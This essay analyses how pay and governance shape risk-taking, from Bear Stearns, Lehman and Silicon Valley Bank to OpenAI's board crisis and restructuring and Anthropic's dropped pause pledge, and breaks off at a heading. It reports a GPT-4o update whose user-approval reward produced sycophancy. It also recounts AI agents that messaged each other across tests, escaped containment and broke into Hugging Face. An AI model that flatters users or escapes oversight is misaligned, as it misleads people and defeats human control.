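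*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) adds up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers received in bonuses and from selling shares between 2000 and 2008.

| Top five executives, in 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327m | $164m |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106m | $850m |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29m | $0 |
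| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798m | $601m |
| Net gain over the period | $664m | $413m |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Both banks had paid large bonuses for 2006 because of record earnings, and neither recovered any of that money when the earnings turned into losses. Both made executives wait five years before selling shares they had received as pay, but most had served long enough that each year they could sell the shares awarded five years earlier.

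These totals show that executives could keep the rewards of good years after a collapse, which gave them a reason to favour short-term results. Bebchuk and colleagues stress that the totals do not show whether this reason influenced any decision. The executives would have been far richer if their banks had survived. Bear Stearns's chief executive still held twice as many shares in 2008 as he had sold since 2000, so he evidently did not expect a collapse.

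In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) studied 95 US banks. They measured how much each chief executive stood to gain, as of the end of 2006, from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. If managers' incentives had been poorly aligned with shareholders' interests, banks whose chief executives had more at stake should have done better in the crisis.

Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse in the crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in the stake was associated with a share return about 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. Larger cash bonuses had no clear link with returns once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for other differences between the banks, and neither did stock options. The chief executives sold few of their shares as the crisis developed, and lost an average of $31m on them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz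 concluded that the chief executives had probably taken risks they believed were good for their shareholders.

### When shareholders gain from tail risk

Both findings can be right, because what is good for a bank's shareholders can be bad for everyone else. Banks run mostly on borrowed money, so their shareholders are in the position of Shavell's judgment-proof firm. Suppose a bank has $100bn of assets, funded by $4bn from shareholders and $96bn from depositors and lenders. It can make a bet with a 95% chance of earning $2bn and a 5% chance of losing $50bn.

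| Who | If the bet succeeds (95%) | If it fails (5%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$2bn | −$4bn | +$1.7bn |
| Depositors, lenders or the public | $0 | −$46bn | −$2.3bn |
| Everyone together | +$2bn | −$50bn | −$0.6bn |

The bet is good for shareholders but bad for society, so a chief executive who serves the shareholders faithfully will take it. Lenders who understood the danger would normally charge the bank more, but they have less reason to if they expect a rescue. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to consider the danger at all. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that deposit insurance can make extra risk worthwhile for shareholders when the premium does not reflect each bank's risk.

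This example also weakens the argument that executives who kept their shares must have been ignorant of the danger. Someone who knew the odds exactly might keep the shares because the bet usually pays. But a chief executive whose fortune is mostly in one bank has good reason to fear the 5% chance of losing, and misjudgement may explain much of what happened.

Bebchuk and colleagues recommend tying pay more closely to long-term results. That would protect long-term shareholders from their managers, but not the public from a bank whose shareholders also want the gamble. Paying staff in shares has the same limit in other industries, including AI. Larger capital requirements deal with the problem more directly. If the shareholders in the example had $50bn at stake, they would bear the whole loss and reject the bet.

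### Risk officers with rank and pay

Another possible remedy is to give more power to the people whose job is to object to risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of these people's standing within a bank. A bank scores higher if its chief risk officer is a senior executive, is among its five best-paid people, and is paid well relative to the chief executive. The index also reflects how experienced and active the board's risk committee is. An earlier version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States.

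Banks that had scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, lower tail risk, and better profits and share returns. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next. The second result qualifies the example of the bet, since it suggests that shareholders did not always lose by having a strong risk officer.

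Banks choose their own risk officers, and a cautious board may both appoint a powerful one and avoid dangerous loans. Measuring risk officers' standing a year earlier makes it less likely that the result reflects promotions made in response to trouble, but a cautious culture could still explain both the officers' standing and the safer lending. High pay can also weaken a risk officer's independence if it depends on the same profits as everyone else's. If rank does matter, it is probably because a risk officer who reports to the chief executive can stop a trade that a junior one can only question.

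### Deferral and clawback

A bank can also defer part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if the profits it was based on turn out to be false. With clawback, the bank demands back money it has already paid. Deferral is easier to enforce because the bank still has the money, whereas an employee told to repay a bonus may have spent it or may go to court.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested the effect of delay in an experiment with loan officers from Indian banks. They randomly assigned the officers different kinds of bonus and had them assess real past loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Bonuses that rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones made officers examine applications more carefully and choose more profitable loans. Officers with more permissive incentives rated the same loans as less risky, so pay affected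 their judgement of risk as well as their willingness to lend. This is some of the best evidence that rewards can influence what trained professionals believe, which the Challenger documents could neither confirm nor rule out.

Delaying the bonus by about three months weakened its good effects, probably because people care less about money they will receive later. But the experiment captured the drawback of deferral more than its benefit. A real bank defers pay because it does not yet know which loans will fail, but the researchers already knew how each loan had turned out, so waiting gave them no new information.

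After the crisis, Britain adopted some of the strictest rules on bankers' pay. Its most senior bankers had to wait up to eight years to receive their bonuses in full, and from 2015 banks had to be able to claw bonuses back for at least seven years. In October 2025 regulators kept the clawback rules but cut the wait to four years and allowed the first payments after one year instead of three. They wanted to make London more competitive with other financial centres.

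Shortening the deferral period makes a disaster less likely to emerge before a bonus is paid. Danielsson and Uthemann report that a typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43. If the chance is the same every year, a crisis has a 17% chance of occurring within eight years of a bonus and a 9% chance within four. Even the old eight-year rule would therefore have released most bonuses before the next crisis. Deferral works better for losses that emerge within a few years, such as those from bad loans or a failed trading strategy at a single bank. The shorter period also makes British banks rely more on clawback, which is harder to enforce.

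### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 with more than $200bn of assets. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. As rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and on 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8bn from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42bn the next day and asked for another $100bn the morning after.

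In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers and board, the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, and a loosening of the rules after 2018. The review covers three things that reformers had tried to improve since the previous crisis: how banks measure risk, the standing of risk officers, and pay.

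According to its own model, Silicon Valley Bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which reduced the risk the model calculated. Suppose a bank holds $100 of bonds with an average life of five years, funded by $100 of deposits that it expects to keep for two years. If interest rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds lose about $10 in value. The bank gains back about $4 because it can keep paying depositors the old, lower rate for two years, so its net loss is about $6. If the managers assume that the deposits will stay for four years, the calculated gain rises to about $8 and the net loss falls to about $2, although the bank has not sold any bonds. The review found that Silicon Valley Bank had little evidence for its new assumption.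 The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it from rising rates.

The chief risk officer stepped down in the same month, and the bank had no replacement for about eight months, even though US law required a bank of its size to have one. Ellul and Yerramilli's results would suggest that a bank in this position was in danger. However, Silicon Valley Bank had bought most of the bonds while the post was filled, so the vacancy cannot explain why it took the risk, though it may help explain why nobody with enough authority insisted on reducing it.

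Senior managers' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and returns to shareholders, and did not take risk into account. Barr concluded that this gave them a financial reason to put short-term profit ahead of managing risk. Selling the bonds early or keeping the hedges could have reduced the profits that determined their pay, while changing an assumption in the model did not. But the executives also owned shares that became almost worthless, and the review found no direct evidence that anyone had changed the model to protect a bonus. They may have believed that interest rates would soon fall.

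Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a weak test of pay reform, because the United States had not carried out the reform. In 2010 Congress told regulators to write rules against bonuses that encourage excessive risk at banks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but had not finished them when the bank failed.

Supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Some supervisory staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

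## OpenAI: a non-profit board, employee shares and release decisions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders, who can gain from risks that mostly fall on others. OpenAI tried to avoid that conflict by placing its business under a board with no duty to investors. On 17 November 2023 this board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

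### A board that owed investors nothing

By 2019 the laboratory needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. The cap limited what investors could gain from an extreme gamble, but it was too high to affect everyday decisions much.

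The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The board's principal was humanity, which cannot appoint or dismiss directors. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The 2019 design dealt carefully with the directors' financial interests but did much less about those of the employees, whose pay included a share of future profits, and of Microsoft, which had invested $13bn by the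 time of the crisis and supplied OpenAI's computing power.

### Four days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, and Brockman then resigned as president. They announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications", KION reported, but gave no example.

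The dismissal came as employees were hoping to sell their shares, and it put the sale in doubt. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, roughly three times its value early that year.

Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes before the public, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. By the Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all employees. It also said the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

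Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the new board, which OpenAI presented as part of a plan to strengthen its governance. The share sale went ahead.

The old board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay. Microsoft had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so it could have rebuilt most of the business by hiring the staff. OpenAI's directors controlled what Jensen and Meckling called a legal fiction, but the employees and suppliers who made it valuable could move their contracts elsewhere.

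Employees may have signed the letter for reasons other than money, since many admired Altman and the board had not explained itself. But once most colleagues had signed, anyone who stayed risked holding shares in a company with no staff. Even employees who privately sided with the board therefore had good reason to sign, so the letter may overstate how many people thought the board was wrong. Employees could in principle use the same leverage to push for caution. For instance, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who reportedly doubted in November 2026 that their strongest models were safe to release could threaten to leave together.

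### Trust, safety and an unpublished report

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

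The review also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had prepared its case and explained it to them, so the reversal does not prove that a non-profit board can never prevail over investors and employees.

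These findings count against the popular view that a cautious board tried to stop a reckless launch. Still, trust matters for safety when directors depend on the chief executive for information. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If her account is accurate, the directors had a hidden-information problem and tried to solve it by replacing the person who supplied the information. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited the review in response.

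Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because OpenAI did not publish the full report. The directors who received it held their seats because of the deal that brought Altman back. Taylor did accept that the previous directors had acted in good faith, as OODA Loop (2024) reported. Personal profit is a poor explanation for Altman's side of the dispute, since he had told Congress in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI.

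### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team called Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and fellow researcher Jan Leike led the team, which was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The promise was for less than it might seem because it was based on the 2023 amount. If OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 4% of the new total.

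Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 that it had never come close to receiving its share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had until 2027 to keep the promise, but it dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike, who had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, complained that the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

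Computing power that a safety team uses is unavailable for training or running products, so this conflict was over a scarce resource as well as values. A product team can point to users and revenue, whereas the benefit of research on future systems is hard to measure. That fits the multitask problem, although a manager might also have judged in good faith that the team's experiments were less useful than others.

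### Vested shares and silence

The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested (already earned) shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

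OpenAI's employees could lose money for talking about a risk, whereas a bank employee with a deferred bonus can lose money if a risk turns out badly. An OpenAI researcher with $2m of vested shares would have borne the whole cost of a public warning, while nearly all the benefit would have gone to other people.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released them from the promise unless the obligation was mutual. The threat may still have had an effect, since OpenAI would have had no need to carry it out if former employees stayed quiet.

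OpenAI could also exert control more subtly, by restricting who could sell shares. It was a private company, so employees could usually sell only in sales that it organised, and its documents let it exclude people from them. A critic could therefore have kept their shares but been unable to sell them. OpenAI later said that former employees could sell on the same terms as current ones.

### What California's SB 53 protects

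California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, or to punish them for doing so. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

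If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500m must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least every quarter. A rule like that might have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when it depended heavily on Altman for information.

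The protection is narrower than this suggests:

- It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer or a contractor may notice a danger first and have no protection under this law.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident and in one of a few specified ways.
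- It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, as several of OpenAI's former employees did.

Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. The law does require large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI wrote a separate, weaker document to comply with the law. OpenAI would probably not violate the law by breaking a promise that appears only in its older, stricter framework.

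### The update that users preferred

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It praised bad ideas and, as OpenAI acknowledged, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

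On 2 May, OpenAI published an account that attributed the change partly to a new training signal. OpenAI trains models by rewarding some answers more than others, and for this update it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9.

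| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With the larger weight, training favours flattery, although nobody asked for it.

The decision to release the update had the same weakness. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, said that its behaviour seemed slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' vague objection and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

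The engineers at Thiokol also had a worry they could not quantify on the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI changed its process so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try new versions early.

This is a good example of the multitask problem but weak evidence of greed. OpenAI wrote the account, and nothing in it shows that anyone released the update to raise revenue. User approval is also reasonable to measure, since a product that people dislike is often bad. The flaw was visible to millions of people within days, which made it much easier to correct than a danger that might stay hidden for years.

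### The October 2025 agreement

Investors still had power over OpenAI after Altman's return. According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI raised $6.6bn in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. Its first plan for doing so would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and in October 2025 they accepted a different arrangement.

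| | 2019 design | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Non-profit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares at closing, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
| Control | Non-profit's board controls the company | Non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors |
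| Place of the mission | Ahead of investors' returns in general | The only permitted consideration in safety and security decisions |

Microsoft held roughly 27% at closing, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider its shareholders and others.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main protections. The company's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its power over directors.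 California can hire experts to review such changes at the foundation's expense.

Taylor argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI's non-profit remained in control after the restructuring and now had a direct path to major resources. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the restructuring agreement required safety to come first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

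The foundation's own finances are one reason for concern. Its stake had risen to nearly $200bn by September 2026, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2bn, twice the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. A director may sincerely believe that a more valuable company means more money for good causes, and a ban on considering shareholders' profits does not clearly prevent the director from taking that into account.

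### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He or his designate also appoints the group's members, usually for a year at a time, and can decide without the group. The framework allows OpenAI to use weaker safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival has released a comparable model without similar safeguards.

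Altman therefore has the final say inside the company, and the foundation's committee can overrule him from outside it. That committee has become more independent. Altman was one of the four directors who led it when OpenAI created it in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), but he left that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

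Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused others by asking for more data. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real power, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed or why.

Nine of the foundation's 11 other directors also sit on the company's board. The two who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties, partly from the company's own compliance officer. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, as saying that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

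In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, to its board and its safety committee. He will attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, the foundation would have a second director without a seat on the company's board, and his appointment meets that promise. Christiano seems unlikely to have been chosen to agree with management, since he has said that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Jordan News, *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, 2026).

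Christiano is also an adviser to the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. Japan's parliamentary commission raised the same concern about officials who joined power companies. Christiano's recusal reduces the conflict of interest but leaves the government with one fewer expert to evaluate models.

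### Escaped AI agents and a part-time committee

The committee's hardest test so far came from models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026 AI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the warnings from OpenAI's disclosures:

- In May a team noticed AI agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
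- On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a security test and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Power over releases comes too late to prevent this kind of accident. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, but the committee can use that authority only if someone tells it what is happening. OpenAI has not said whether it told the committee about the earlier warnings. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff of their own. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a grant-making organisation,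 which would mean that the committee relies on the company it oversees for information.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. Its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it takes to run the models being watched. These steps are expensive for a company racing its competitors, although OpenAI took them after the breach.

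The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the highest risk level, Critical, and that it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 it decided that its next model, Astra, might be at that level for cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, saying in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks before the release that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

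### The courts and the stock market

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued for $150bn over its move away from its non-profit origins. A jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Holding OpenAI to its mission now falls mainly to the two attorneys general. Their agreements give them regular information about its governance but no vote on individual models. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI separately, alleging that its protections for minors are inadequate.

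OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential papers in mid-2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman repeated in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

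The foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares that only the foundation's board can decide to give up, so a stock market listing would not by itself end that control. A listing would make employees less dependent on share sales that OpenAI organises, so employees who leave and criticise the company would have less to fear. But employees and directors would also see a share price every day, and a decision to hold back a model could lower it within hours.

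## Anthropic: safety commitments under competition and a stock market listing

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that November.

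### Why both developers hurry

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of $100bn. If both are careful or both are fast, they split it evenly. If only one is fast, it gets $80bn and the careful one gets $20bn. Each fast developer adds a 5% chance of an accident that wipes out the prize and costs the public $1,000bn.

| One developer's expected gain | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
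| Careful | $50bn | $19bn |
| Fast | $76bn | $45bn |

If one developer is fast and its rival is careful, the fast one has a 95% chance of collecting $80bn, an expected value of $76bn. If both are fast, each has a 90% chance of collecting $50bn.

Each developer is therefore $26bn better off hurrying than being careful, whatever its rival does. Both hurry, and each ends up with $45bn instead of the $50bn it would have had if both had been careful. Economists call this kind of coordination failure a prisoner's dilemma. The developers lose $10bn between them, while the public's expected loss is $100bn.

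Developers would still have an incentive to be fast if the numbers changed moderately, for example if each fast developer added a 37% chance of an accident, or if a fast developer won only 53% of the market against a careful rival. Liability would make caution worthwhile only if a developer expected to pay more than $520bn for an accident it caused, and few companies could pay that much. A developer would also choose caution if it counted each dollar of public loss as at least 52 cents of its own.

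### What changes the result

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill, which is partly luck, and chooses how many precautions to take. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from zero, where a team does not care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

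Suppose two teams have an enmity of one, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Suppose also that the most that skill can add to a score equals what a team gains by dropping every precaution. Cutting precautions by one percentage point then raises a team's chance of winning by one point. It also makes a disaster one point more likely if the team wins, which it does half the time. These effects balance when each team takes half the possible precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

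The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for some other cases:

| Race | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity of one | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity of one | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity of one half | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity of one, skill matters twice as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |

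More teams and more enmity between them usually raise the danger. It also rises when teams know how skilled they and their rivals are, which the paper describes as surprising. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the danger is greater when the second team is close behind. AI developers now publish test scores for each new model, so they know fairly well how close their rivals are.

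The model assumes a single race with one winner, and it varies how much teams know about each other's skill but not their precautions. Its results therefore don't count against having inspectors check whether a rival is keeping a safety agreement.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help companies escape such a race: trust between developers, a large shared gain if all are careful, a large shared loss if none are, little to lose by being careful when others are not, and little to gain by rushing when others are careful. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

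Trust on its own would not help in the $100bn example, because a developer earns more by racing even if its rival is certain to be careful. But if customers would spend more on AI from an industry they considered safe, the prize might rise to $160bn when both developers are careful. Each would then get $80bn, more than the $76bn it could get by racing against a careful rival. A careful developer would still get only $19bn against a rival that races, instead of the $45bn it would get by racing too, so it should be careful only if it is at least 87% sure that the other will be. Steps that build trust can then change the outcome. Askell and colleagues suggest joint research, correcting exaggerated beliefs about rivals, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

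Askell and colleagues also doubt that racing always benefits a company. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit to study a bad case, and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Anthropic's founders said they would behave differently from such companies.

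### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what a model could do. The policy committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, whatever its competitors were doing. In the example above, this is a promise to stay careful and accept $19bn if the rival is fast.

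In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no such unilateral promise. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is much looser than the old one because it depends on the company's own belief rather than on a failure to put safeguards in place.

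Critics see the change as proof that Anthropic kept its promise only until doing so became expensive. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that organisers of a public statement against Anthropic cited the February decision among their reasons. In the game, a lone pause costs the careful developer $26bn and does not reduce the rival's accident risk, which supports the company's reasoning. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to be careful whatever competitors do is valuable only if the company keeps it when they are careless.

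The timing is also awkward, because seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's AI agents had just broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet.

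Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second and third need other parties, and Amodei noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. In November he added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily.

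### Rules that depend on a rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to weaken its safeguards after a rival's risky release. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's current policy allows for rivals differently. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the company may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already create. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints most of the directors, must explicitly approve the company's risk report.

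A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one. If Anthropic promised to be careful no matter what, its rival could earn $76bn by racing but only $50bn by being careful. If Anthropic promised to match the rival's behaviour, the rival would earn $45bn by racing and $50bn by being careful, so caution would pay. But this works only if the rival believes the promise and Anthropic can respond before the rival has won the market.

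With more developers, rules like these can also lower everyone's standards. Suppose five developers each add five percentage points to the chance of an accident. Each can truthfully say that four-fifths of the danger would remain if it stopped, but if all five proceed on that basis, the chance is 25%. One careless company can release the others from their stricter rules, even if they would all prefer to keep them. The requirement that Anthropic's trust approve such an argument matters because somebody with no shares in the company has to accept it.

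### Four directors out of seven

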